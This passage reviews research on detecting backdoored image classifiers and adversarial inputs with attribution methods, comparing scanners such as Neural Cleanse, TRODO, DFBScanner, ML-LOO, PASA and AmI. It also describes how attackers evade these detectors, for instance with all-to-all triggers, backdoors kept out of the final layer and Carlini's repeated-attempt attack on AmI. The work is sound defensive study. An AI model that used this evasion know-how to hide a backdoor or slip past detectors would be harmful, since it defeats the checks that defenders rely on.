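The advantage over Cassandra is clear only in Round 2, and Sikka and colleagues had to write their own version of Cassandra because its code was not public. Rounds 2 and 3 are harder than Round 1. They contain 23 network architectures instead of 3, and their triggers include colour filters as well as polygons. Some of the triggers work on only one or two classes of image.

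Detection depends heavily on the type of trigger and how many classes it affects. On subsets of Round 2, a version of the detector scored 0.83 for polygons and 0.65 for filters, which alter the whole image. It scored 0.95 when the trigger worked on images of every class, 0.63 when it worked on two classes and 0.55, close to guessing, when it worked on one. An attacker who wants only stop signs misread has no reason to use a trigger that works on every class, which is the easiest kind to detect.

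Researchers at SRI International, where Sikka and colleagues worked, later applied attributions to agents trained to move through a simulated world containing lava. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one example in which a clean agent's attributions included negative scores that counted against moving into the lava, and a backdoored agent's did not. A classifier trained on such attributions from known clean and backdoored agents reached an AUROC of 0.99, and 0.98 on randomized versions of the environment without any tuning. A detector that measured only how much the attributions vary could overlook the missing negative scores in that example.

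### Drawing what a class responds to

A saliency map is specific to one image, but Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, computed one picture per class, meant to show what the model associates with that class in general. The picture starts black. In each of 650 steps, the algorithm subtracts it from a batch of 128 images, averages the gradients that would push the model towards the chosen class, and adjusts the picture accordingly. It also limits the picture's overall strength, since otherwise a few extreme values could account for the whole effect on the model. A second stage uses the network's activations to remove noise, and the two stages alternate.

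Akhtar and Jalwana tried this on three backdoored ImageNet classifiers with visible triggers. In all three, the picture for the target class contained a recognisable trace of the trigger. In their example, a Nike logo made the model output "castle", and traces of the logo appeared in the castle pictures. Like NeuronInspect, the method depends on persistence across images, since averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one of them.

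Three models show that the trace can appear, but they are too few to establish a detection rate. A method that worked on only 37% of backdoored models would still succeed on all three about one time in twenty. The experiment also began with models known to be backdoored and with known target classes. A real defender would have to inspect every class of a model that may well be clean, and Akhtar and Jalwana give no rule for deciding when an odd shape counts as a trigger. A logo is easy to recognise as foreign to a castle, but a trigger that looks like a window would be hard to tell from part of the building. The method is also slow. One picture takes about 19 minutes for the network they tested, so all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 13 days on one graphics card.

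### When no class stands out

NeuronInspect and Neural Cleanse both assume that a backdoor has one target class, which can stand out from the rest. An attacker can avoid this with an all-to-all backdoor, in which every class is a target because the trigger shifts each class to a different wrong one, for example each digit to the next.

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) tested Neural Cleanse and other scanners, but not NeuronInspect. Neural Cleanse's average accuracy was 55.0% on ordinary backdoors and 23.1% on all-to-all ones. Half of the models were clean, so a scanner that missed every backdoor but flagged no clean models would have been right 50% of the time. To score only 23.1%, Neural Cleanse must have flagged more than half of the clean models.

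Outlier tests also need enough classes. If a malware detector's two classes score 4 and 10, the median is 7 and both scores are 3 away from it, so both classes have an anomaly index of 1. The same happens with any two different scores, so neither class in a two-class model can ever reach NeuronInspect's threshold of 2. Sikka and colleagues suggest that the number of classes also explains why Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing in TrojAI's Round 1, where every model had five classes, and somewhat better in later rounds with up to 25.

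A class can also be an outlier when no one has planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for shortcuts that models learn without an attacker, such as associating cows with grass. A model with such a shortcut may respond to the same small cue in almost every image, much as a backdoored model does. Whether this counts as a false alarm is debatable, because an attacker could exploit the shortcut too.

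Comparing the model with reference models doesn't require one class to stand out from the others, but the defender has to obtain the reference models. The detector based on counterfactual attributions was trained on hundreds of labelled models similar to those in its test. Reese and colleagues found that methods developed for one kind of AI often failed on another and took substantial work to adapt.

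### Scanners of 2025 and 2026

Recent scanners for image models mostly do without saliency maps. TRODO, the method that Mirzaei and colleagues propose, distorts images until they no longer resemble the training data, then makes small changes to them that are designed to raise the model's confidence. Let $p(x)$ be the model's highest class probability for image $x$, and $x^*$ the changed version of $x$. The score for a model is the average of

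$$p(x^*) - p(x)$$

over the distorted images. A backdoored model tends to have a larger score, because the small changes can imitate parts of the trigger. The suspicious model is therefore the less stable one, whereas NeuronInspect looks for a class that is too stable.

TRODO compares the score with that of a clean reference model, so it doesn't need one class to stand out. It correctly classified 90.7% of models with ordinary backdoors or none, and 87.5% when the backdoors were all-to-all. On TrojAI's Rounds 1 to 3, its accuracy was 85.7%, 78.1% and 77.2%. These accuracies can't be compared directly with the AUROCs that Sikka and colleagues reported, but TRODO achieved them without training on backdoored models. On the later Round 11, its accuracy fell to 61.3%.

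*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which needs no images. It examines the weights of the final layer, much as someone inspecting the four-feature model might notice the weight of 8. It summarises the weights and biases for each class with up to 62 statistics and compares the result with the average for clean models. It detected 97.2% of 4,320 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4.2% of 382 clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. In a smaller test with 210 clean models, its false positive rate was 0.95%, while Neural Cleanse detected 45.3% of backdoored models with a false positive rate of 13.8%. DFBScanner also detected all 120 models with all-to-all backdoors.

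These results depend on having many reference models. Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to set the scanner's thresholds for each dataset and architecture. Detection remained high when they instead looked for outliers in a batch of mostly clean models, but a defender with a single downloaded model has no such batch.

An attacker can also keep the backdoor out of the final layer by copying that layer from a clean model and training only the rest. This reduced the detection rate to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points and attack success by 8 to 9 points. A saliency map might still reveal the backdoor, because an input gradient passes through every layer, but none of the seven rival scanners that Yu and colleagues tested uses saliency maps.

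Other recent methods scan models that do more than classify images. *EntropyScan* (2026) covers models that combine images with text. DistScan, from *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), is for models that locate and label every object in a scene. It runs the model on clean images and collects its raw predictions, before the usual step that merges duplicates. It flags the model if the predicted classes appear in proportions very different from those in the training data. The defender needs to know the training proportions but not the model's weights. In tests on backdoors that affect every object in a scene, DistScan's average accuracy was 27 percentage points higher than the best existing method's.

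According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse also uses, was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme. It searches for an input pattern that activates the backdoor, giving the defender a candidate trigger to test. The search is slow, however, and weight analysis takes much less computation. Weight analysis worked best on small models with reference sets and became much less effective on large ones, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out statistically.

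## Adversarial inputs: how attributions spread and how they react to noise

Unlike a patch trigger, which sits in one place and works on any image, most adversarial attacks change almost every pixel by a few brightness steps and compute a new pattern for each image. An adversarial image therefore usually has no suspicious region to cut out. Scanning the model doesn't help either, because nobody has tampered with it. Detectors measure how the attribution scores are distributed over the whole image, or disturb the image and record how the scores and the output change.

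Most of the experiments use the same few attacks. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, whichever increases the model's error. BIM does this repeatedly in small steps. PGD also takes small steps but starts from a random point close to the original image. DeepFool and CW look for a small change just big enough to flip the label.

### How widely the scores spread

In ML-LOO, Yang and colleagues compute leave-one-out scores for the probability of the predicted class, with zero as the reference value. These scores varied more across an adversarial image than across a clean one. Yang and colleagues measure the variation with the interquartile range,

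$$\operatorname{IQR}(\phi) = Q_{0.75}(\phi) - Q_{0.25}(\phi),$$

where $Q_p$ is the value that a fraction $p$ of the scores fall below. The basic detector flags an image whose range exceeds a threshold. The standard deviation worked almost as well on CIFAR-10.

Suppose the eight values in a clean image have attribution scores of (−0.03, −0.01, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.03). The middle half of the scores runs from −0.01 to 0.01, so the interquartile range is 0.02. If an attack multiplies every score by ten, the interquartile range rises to 0.2, but if it changes only the last score, from 0.03 to 0.9, the interquartile range stays at 0.02. The interquartile range therefore doesn't reflect the kind of concentrated saliency map that reveals a small patch.

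Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks move images into an unstable region near the boundary between two classes. The scores would spread out there because the same change in the model's output moves the probability more. With two classes, the probability of the predicted class is $1/(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is its lead over the other class. If zeroing a pixel reduces $m$ by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 falls by 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 falls by only 0.001. An ordinary photograph also lies near the boundary if the model gives the two classes similar probabilities, so it could cause a false alarm.

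### When the model is confident in the wrong label

An attacker can evade the basic detector by making the model more confident in the wrong label. The CW attack has a setting for how far the wrong class's score must exceed the right one's. At zero, the attack stops just past the decision boundary. At a high setting, the model becomes almost certain of the wrong label, so zeroing one pixel hardly changes the probability. Yang and colleagues found that the basic detector and several older ones fail against such images.

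Their solution is to compute the same scores for neurons inside the network. An adversarial image starts out almost identical to the original and ends up with a confident wrong label, so its internal representation must drift away from the original's somewhere in between. Yang and colleagues expected the middle layers to show signs of uncertainty that the output no longer has. For each neuron $n$ with activation $f_n$, they compute

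$$\phi_{n,i} = f_n(x) - f_n(x_{(i)}),$$

take the interquartile range over all $i$, and feed the ranges for many neurons into a logistic regression. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the method runs the network 3,073 times per image. The extra neurons need no further runs, because the network computes their activations anyway.

The regression learns how much weight to give each neuron and whether a wide or a narrow spread is suspicious. It needs adversarial images to learn this, while the basic detector needs only a threshold. Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 adversarial images from each attack, along with the 1,000 originals, and tested it on another 1,000 pairs.

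On MNIST, the AUROC was 1.000 for all six attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, it was between 0.981 and 0.999. Results at a 1% false positive rate were less consistent. Against the CW attack, the detector caught 86% of adversarial images on that network, 33% on a second CIFAR-10 network and 7% on a network trained on CIFAR-100. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 was still 0.958.

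Yang and colleagues trained the detector on CW images with a mixture of confidence settings. On new images from the same mixture, it had an AUROC of 0.840, while the three rival detectors scored between 0.620 and 0.649. Its AUROC was highest on the highest-confidence images, at 0.988, and lowest on those with the setting at zero, at 0.711. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 87% of the high-confidence images and 12% of the low-confidence ones. The multi-layer version thus solved the problem it was designed for, but after this training it was weak against the low-confidence images that the basic detector was meant to catch.

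A defender may not know which attack to train a detector on. The table compares detectors trained on the attack they are tested on with a detector trained only on CW, all for the CIFAR-10 ResNet. The percentages are the share of adversarial images caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Attack in the test | Trained on that attack | Trained on CW |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.994 / 89% | 0.992 / 72% |
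| Boundary (uses only the model's labels) | 0.997 / 92% | 0.994 / 82% |
| JSMA (changes few pixels) | 0.981 / 46% | 0.984 / 45% |
| PGD | 0.999 / 96% | 0.879 / 21% |
| FGSM | 0.997 / 82% | 0.796 / 4% |

The detector transfers to the first three unknown attacks, but not to FGSM at any threshold a busy service could use, so the results only partly support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that it transfers to unknown attacks. The drop for PGD may be partly due to harder test images, since a rival detector's scores suggest that the transfer test mixed attack strengths.

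Whether adversarial images widen or narrow the spread of attributions is also less settled than ML-LOO suggests. In their 2023 review, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues measured the spread of plain gradients on clean and PGD images, using the median distance of the scores from their median. The spread for adversarial images was wider on MNIST but narrower on CIFAR-10. With a separate rule for each dataset, the detector caught 82% of adversarial images on MNIST and 93.5% on CIFAR-10. A rescaled interquartile range was lower for adversarial images on both datasets, so the two measures of spread gave opposite results on MNIST. Yang and colleagues had found a wider spread for adversarial images on CIFAR-10, but they used leave-one-out scores, CW images and a different network, and neither study shows which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

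### Hiding the highest-scoring pixels

SentiNet pastes a high-scoring region onto other images, whereas *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) hides the high-scoring pixels in the suspect image itself. The method computes integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline, ranks the pixels with positive scores, and blackens more and more of them, highest first, until the label changes. An image whose label changes early is suspicious. The test needs no training data or examples of attacks.

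The idea is that a wrong label depends on a few pixels with high scores, while the evidence for a correct label is spread over the whole object. The signal is that adversarial labels are less stable. On ImageNet photographs, blackening the top 0.4% of pixels had these effects:

| Images | Share whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Clean | 33% |
| PGD | 71% |
| FGSM, three strengths | 71–76% |
| DeepFool | 95% |
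| CW | 97% |
| Adversarial patches, three designs | 98.1–99.7% |

The share of clean images whose label changes is the false positive rate, and one in three is too high for most uses. Blackening only 0.1% of the pixels still changed the label of 18% of clean images. On MNIST, blackening the top 20% of pixels changed 19% of clean labels and between 53% and 72% of adversarial ones.

Patches are the easiest case because the pixels that cause the error are all in one place. Detection worked better for smaller patches than for larger ones.

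These results don't prove that the other attacks rely on a few pixels. An image that lies just past a class boundary may lose its label after almost any disturbance. The ImageNet figures fit this simpler explanation, since DeepFool and CW look for the smallest change that fools the model and their labels were the least stable. The MNIST figures fit it less well, because CW images kept their labels more often than any other adversarial images. Blackening the same number of random pixels would help distinguish the two explanations, but Jha and colleagues don't report this test.

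They also offer a theorem that if hiding some of the top pixels changes the label, hiding all of them does too. One test at the largest share would then be enough, which saves computation. The theorem assumes that removing positively scored pixels always pushes the output in the same direction. This may not hold for a neural network, because the effect of one pixel can depend on which others are present.

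### Adding noise

PASA disturbs the whole image instead of selected pixels. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues use it as follows:

1. They add Gaussian noise $\eta$ to the image, with a standard deviation set to a fixed share of the image's brightness range.
2. They run the model on both versions and add up the absolute changes in the logits, the raw class scores before the model turns them into probabilities. This is the prediction sensitivity, $\delta_1 = \lVert Z(x+\eta) - Z(x) \rVert_1$.
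3. They measure the attribution sensitivity, $\delta_2$, in the same way, with integrated gradients in place of logits.
4. They compare each number with a threshold. The thresholds come from 5,000 clean training images and a separate clean validation set, and are set to flag 1%, 5% or 10% of clean images.

Logits keep information that probabilities lose. If one class's logit is 10 higher than another's and noise raises the gap to 20, the gap doubles but the probability barely moves from 0.99995.

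PASA needs only one noisy copy of each image, whereas an earlier noise-based detector needs more than 2,000. Bhusal and colleagues describe PASA as unsupervised because its thresholds come from clean images. However, they chose the noise level by testing several on a validation set that included adversarial images. The defender also has to know whether a large change or a small one is suspicious, and cannot learn this from clean images.

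The paper gives two incompatible versions of PASA's final decision rule. In one passage, PASA rejects an image if either number fails its threshold, and in another, only if both do. If each threshold wrongly flags 1% of clean images, the first rule could wrongly flag up to 2%, while the second would wrongly flag at most 1%.

### Does the attribution repeat what the output shows?

Bhusal and colleagues derive a link between the two sensitivities for a network with a single layer, $f(x) = h\big(\sum_j w_j x_j\big)$, where $h$ is any smooth function. Let $x'$ be the baseline and $v$ a point on the straight path from $x'$ to $x$. The gradient at $v$ is

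$$\frac{\partial f(v)}{\partial v_i} = w_i\, h'\Big(\sum_j w_j v_j\Big).$$

The factor $h'$ is the same for every feature, so the features differ only in their weights and in how far each one moves from the baseline. Integrating along the path gives

$$\phi_i(x) = \big[f(x) - f(x')\big]\, \frac{w_i (x_i - x'_i)}{\sum_j w_j (x_j - x'_j)}.$$

Each feature receives a share of the total change in output equal to its share of the weighted sum. Bhusal and colleagues then approximate the difference between the noisy and original attributions by treating the original image as the baseline for the noisy one:

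$$\delta_2 \approx \big|f(x+\eta) - f(x)\big| \cdot \frac{\sum_i |w_i \eta_i|}{\big|\sum_i w_i \eta_i\big|}.$$

Because the weights are fixed, they conclude that attribution sensitivity is proportional to the change in output. Yang and colleagues had also suggested that unstable attributions may reflect an unstable model rather than a flaw in the attribution method.

However, the fraction in the last formula depends on the noise. In the four-feature model with weights (1, 2, 1, 8), for example, adding noise of (0.2, −0.1, 0, 0) to the clean input (1, 1, 1, 0) leaves the score at 4 because the two changes cancel. The attributions still move from (1, 2, 1, 0) to (1.2, 1.8, 1, 0), a total change of 0.4. Attributions can therefore change when the output does not, even in a linear model. The derivation also relies on the shared factor $h'$, which deep networks lack.

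If the two sensitivities were proportional by the same factor for every image, they would rank images identically and there would be no reason to compute both. Bhusal and colleagues tested each one alone. The table averages their reported AUROCs over 13 combinations of attack and strength. VGG and MobileNet are two other convolutional networks.

| Dataset and network | Change in logits alone | Change in attributions alone | Both |
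|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Attributions add nothing on MNIST and little on CIFAR-10 with VGG. They supply almost all of the useful signal on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, and the combination works clearly better than either part alone on the last three networks.

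The average AUROC of 0.45 for logits on the CIFAR-10 ResNet combines results in opposite directions. At the weakest attack strength, their AUROC was 0.77 against FGSM but 0.13 against PGD, so no single rule could catch both. Attributions did better on this network because their direction stayed the same, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.88 against the same two attacks.

On the ImageNet ResNet, attributions alone had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.93 against FGSM, depending on attack strength, but only 0.13 to 0.23 against PGD, where they ranked the images in the wrong order. Logits alone scored about 0.8 against PGD, and combining them with attributions scored at least 0.97. Bhusal and colleagues don't show why adding attributions helps so much when they perform so poorly alone. The two signals may detect different images.

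### Why the direction reverses

On MNIST, the attributions of adversarial images react more to noise than those of clean images, but on CIFAR-10 they react less. Bhusal and colleagues found the same reversal in the logits, and CIFAR-100 and ImageNet behaved like CIFAR-10. A detector built on the MNIST result would therefore accept the images most likely to be adversarial on the other three datasets and reject those least likely to be.

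They explain this by where the images lie in the space of all possible inputs. Handwritten digits occupy a small, simple part of that space. A clean digit lies well inside that part, so noise has little effect, while an adversarial digit lies close to the edge and noise pushes it out. Colour photographs are more complicated, and many clean ones lie close to a class boundary, so noise changes the output a lot. An adversarial photograph already lies outside the region covered by the training data and far from any boundary, so a little more noise makes little difference.

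Two observations support this account. Bhusal and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the features in each network's second-to-last layer, using 10,000 clean images and their FGSM versions. The two groups overlapped on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 most adversarial images fell outside the clean group. Stronger attacks on CIFAR-10 also produced images that reacted less to noise, as one would expect if they lay further from the boundary. The map is weak evidence, since reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can distort distances.

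The account also can't explain why the direction changes between attacks on the same network, as it did for FGSM and PGD. The best noise level also differed between datasets. It was 0.5% of the brightness range on MNIST (about 1 step on a 255-step scale), 15% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (about 38 steps), and 35% on ImageNet (about 89 steps). The MNIST noise is much smaller than an attack of 8 brightness steps, so it tests how the model behaves right around the image. The ImageNet noise is strong enough to damage the picture's ordinary content. The experiments don't separate the effect of the dataset from that of the noise level.

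The kind of disturbance may also matter. Jha and colleagues found that adversarial ImageNet photographs lose their labels more easily than clean ones when the pixels with the highest attributions are blacked out, yet Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial photographs react less to noise. These results are compatible because a black mask removes the evidence for one label, while noise weakens the evidence for all of them. A defender who calls adversarial images "stable" or "unstable" therefore has to name the disturbance.

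### Strong averages, weak attacks

Bhusal and colleagues compared PASA with several detectors that, like PASA, set their thresholds using clean images. These include MagNet, which flags images that a denoising network reconstructs poorly, and U-LOO, their own simplified version of ML-LOO. The table gives average AUROC over 14 combinations of attack and strength.

| Dataset and network | PASA | U-LOO | MagNet |
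|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

U-LOO is only a partial replication of ML-LOO, so its fall from 0.90 on MNIST to 0.51 on CIFAR-10 with VGG may not reflect how the full method would perform. U-LOO measures the spread of integrated gradients at the output layer only, while the full ML-LOO uses leave-one-out scores from many layers and trains on adversarial images. Yang and colleagues had already found integrated gradients less effective than leave-one-out for this purpose. U-LOO was also limited because it always treats a wide spread as the sign of an attack. On ImageNet, its AUROC against BIM and CW was between 0.11 and 0.19, which means that those adversarial images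 usually had a narrower spread than clean ones.

PASA's averages include attacks of up to 64 brightness steps, a quarter of the full scale. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would make much smaller changes. At 8 steps, PASA's average on the CIFAR-10 ResNet over FGSM, PGD and BIM falls from 0.93 to 0.82. The share of images caught at a nominal 1% false positive rate falls much further. PASA's 82.2% against CW on this network was for an attack that could change each pixel by up to 38 steps. At 8 steps, it caught 22.6% of FGSM images, 12.8% of PGD images and 3.2% of BIM images, the last only slightly better than flagging images at random.

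The gap between BIM and PGD is puzzling because the attacks are similar. BIM took 10 steps from the original image, and PGD took 40 from a random point nearby. Yet on MNIST, at a 1% false positive rate, PASA detected every PGD image but only 2.7% to 4% of BIM images. Bhusal and colleagues attribute the poor result to MNIST's low resolution, which limits integrated gradients to few pixels, but the PGD images had the same resolution. PGD's random start might matter, since it adds noise before the attack begins.

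Tests against other kinds of attack are limited. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, PASA scored only 0.59 against a version of PGD that limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, and whose images differed far less from the originals. Bhusal and colleagues state that PASA does not work directly on adversarial patches, the case where masking did best. When an attacker targeted both of PASA's signals, the AUROC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet fell from 0.98 to 0.69.

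On computer network traffic, PASA detected five attacks with AUROCs between 0.97 and 0.99, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for U-LOO. However, the attacks changed the traffic statistics directly, and Bhusal and colleagues warn that some of the resulting inputs may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send.

### Detectors of 2026

Some recent detectors use more of the network's internal processing and depend less on pixel attributions. *NeuroTrace* (2026) builds on an earlier method that uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time to compute attributions. The earlier method keeps only the neurons that matter most to the prediction and learns what their connections look like for clean images. NeuroTrace records a wider graph of the computation, so it can also use signals from neurons that the attribution would filter out.

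*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* compares each input with its nearest neighbours among other examples, so it does not have to assume in which direction adversarial inputs differ. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, with the same settings as for backdoors, its AUROC was 0.972 against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and 0.888 against Square, which needs no gradients.

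Detectors that use a network's internal values may stop working when the developer replaces the network. ML-LOO's regression, for example, has one input for each neuron it monitors, and a new network has different neurons. *GraphRectify* (2026) addresses this by representing the internal values as a graph and transferring a trained detector from one network to another. Its final tests use attacks designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.

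## Disagreement between models and between explanation methods

PASA keeps the network fixed and changes the image. AmI, a detector for face recognition, instead runs the same image through the original network and an altered copy. It rejects the image if the two networks identify different people, on the assumption that an adversarial label is less stable than a correct one.

### A second network that favours facial features

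Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, reasoned that a network should recognise people by features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, which an adversarial attack barely changes. If the network still names the wrong person, neurons unrelated to those features are probably responsible. AmI therefore looks for the neurons tied to each feature, called attribute witnesses. For the nose, it runs two tests:

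1. It replaces the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and keeps the neurons that change more than the median for their layer.
2. It copies the original nose onto other faces and keeps the neurons that change no more than the median.

A witness must pass both tests. Tao and colleagues used ten photographs and had people label the features. They found fewer than 20 witnesses per feature in each layer of VGG-Face, a widely used face recognition network. A small classifier given only the witnesses' values was at least 93.5% accurate at detecting whether a picture contained the feature, or 84.5% on a separate collection of faces.

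The altered copy strengthens the witnesses and weakens the other neurons. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' values in a layer. A non-witness neuron with a value $v$ above $\mu$ changes to

$$v' = e^{-\frac{v-\mu}{\alpha\sigma}}\, v,$$

and a witness changes to

$$v' = \epsilon v + \Big(1 - e^{-\frac{v-\min}{\beta\sigma}}\Big) v,$$

where $\min$ is the smallest value. Tao and colleagues give the settings as $\alpha = 100$, $\epsilon = 1.15$ and $\beta = 60$. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens the witnesses more. For example, a witness three standard deviations above the minimum grows by a factor of 1.20 when $\beta$ is 60 and 1.60 when $\beta$ is 5. These changes build up from layer to layer. In some layers the copy also trims the edges of the non-witness grids and stretches what remains back to full size.

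AmI detected between 85% and 100% of adversarial faces, depending on the attack, at a false positive rate of 9.9%. Feature squeezing, an older method that checks whether smoothing an image and reducing its colour depth changes the label, detected 20% to 77% at a false positive rate of 23.3%.

Most of AmI's success came from the weakening step. Weakening alone caught 71% to 99%, while strengthening alone caught at most 19% of faces with an adversarial patch or printed glasses. Tao and colleagues count the trimming as part of the weakening and don't test it separately. Some of the detection may therefore come from distorting the network's internal representation of the face, an effect that has little to do with noses or eyes.

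### Twenty-five attempts

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, concluded that AmI is not robust. Its detection rate in this test was 0%, below its false positive rate of 9.9%.

Carlini picked a wrong label at random and built an adversarial image that the original network confidently gave that label. The attack could change each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range, about a third of what most studies allow. Carlini then checked whether the altered copy of the network gave the same wrong label. If it didn't, AmI would have rejected the image, so Carlini started again. The attack always succeeded, after a median of 25 attempts.

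The attack took AmI into account only when choosing which image to keep, not when constructing each one. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would imply a chance of about 3%, so AmI probably rejected most individual attempts. This offers little protection if the defender's code is public, because an attacker can run the attempts on their own computer and submit only the image that works.

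### The dispute over one parameter

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) reran the code with $\beta$ at 60 and also measured 0% detection against Carlini's attack. They reproduced the detection rates that Tao and colleagues had reported for other attacks only after adjusting $\beta$ separately for each attack. In the table, "first" and "next" are two ways of choosing the wrong label.

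| Attack | Reported by Tao and colleagues | Rerun with $\beta = 60$ | $\beta$ that matched the reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

With $\beta$ set to 5, AmI caught all the images from Carlini's attack that it had previously missed. Ma and colleagues concluded that AmI still works against this attack, and that Carlini's evaluation was flawed because it counted only images on which both networks gave the same wrong label.

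They are right that 0% is not the detection rate over all attempts, but their result is a weak defence of AmI. They chose the value of $\beta$ after seeing the attack, and the six tests in the table need five different values, whereas a defender has to settle on one without knowing which attack is coming. They show only four images. Carlini's procedure had also selected images that passed a copy built with $\beta$ at 60, and an attacker facing a different copy would select images that pass that one. Even the exact matches in the table prove little about how Tao and colleagues obtained their results, since adjusting a parameter for each attack can reproduce almost any detection rate.

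The most serious gap is that Ma and colleagues give no false positive rate for the new values. Strengthening the witnesses further will also change the labels of more ordinary faces. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, later published counts that give some idea of how large this effect is. They generated images with the CW attack and counted the many that failed to fool the original network as benign.

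| $\beta$ | Benign images flagged | Adversarial images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 of 4,251 (0.2%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| 5 | 4,948 of 5,385 (92%) | 1,320 of 1,320 (100%) |

With $\beta$ set to 5, AmI caught every adversarial image but also rejected 92% of benign ones. A detector that flagged 92% of images at random would have caught all four images shown in 2023 about 71% of the time.

The 92% is only a rough guide to the rate on ordinary photographs, because an attack had already altered these images. The two rows are also hard to reconcile. Only 0.3% of the images in the first row fooled the original network, compared with 20% in the second, even though $\beta$ doesn't affect that network. Ma and Ye don't explain the difference, and the first row covers fewer images.

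They also found that AmI's results varied with the operating system and with the software library that ran the network, although they tested only a few images in each setting. The results may differ between the two libraries because their versions of VGG-Face differ in accuracy. A defender would have to recalibrate AmI after changing the operating system or the library.

### Checking several explanations of one prediction

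*ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021), designed for image classifiers, uses one network and explains each prediction with five attribution methods. Three are gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The fourth is guided backpropagation, a gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network. The fifth is a variant of relevance propagation that uses patterns learned from data. Vardhan and colleagues left out the plain gradient because it performed badly in validation.

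ExAD uses a separate small detector for each combination of class and explanation method, so ten classes and five methods require 50 detectors. When the classifier labels an image "shirt", each of the five shirt detectors checks whether its method's map for that image resembles the same method's maps for real shirts. ExAD rejects the image if any of the five raises an alarm. It therefore compares each new map with trusted maps from the same method, not with maps from other methods.

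One version of ExAD trains each detector on maps of normal images and maps of adversarial images that the network assigned to the same class. The other needs no attack examples. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on normal maps only. If $h(x)$ is the map for image $x$ and $\hat h(x)$ is its reconstruction, the detector raises an alarm when

$$\lVert h(x) - \hat h(x) \rVert_2 > t.$$

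Vardhan and colleagues set each threshold $t$ to flag at most 0.2% of the normal maps in a validation set, so five detectors together could flag at most 1% of the normal validation images.

On new images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the autoencoder version caught at least 99% of the adversarial images from each of six attacks and wrongly flagged between 0.62% and 0.85% of normal images. The version trained on attack examples caught at least 98% and wrongly flagged between 0.90% and 1.08%. When Vardhan and colleagues trained it on only one form of the CW attack, its detection rate against some other attacks fell to between 86% and 91%.

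These rates are much higher than PASA's at similar false positive rates, but the tests were easier in some ways. Two of the six attacks could change each pixel by 0.3, which is about 77 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Every attack aimed for the class that follows the correct one in the list, so all the adversarial "shirts" came from a single other class. A detector trained on them could have learned to recognise that class instead of signs of an attack. This would not explain the autoencoder's results, since the autoencoder never trained on adversarial images, but neither version has results for images that could come from any class.

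### Learning from examples of attacks

The X-Ensemble detector in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) computes four maps for the predicted class, using the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. A separate neural network classifies each map, and a fifth classifies the image itself, as clean, altered by an attack that limits the change to each pixel (like FGSM), or altered by one that limits the total change (like DeepFool). A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, combines the five results into one.

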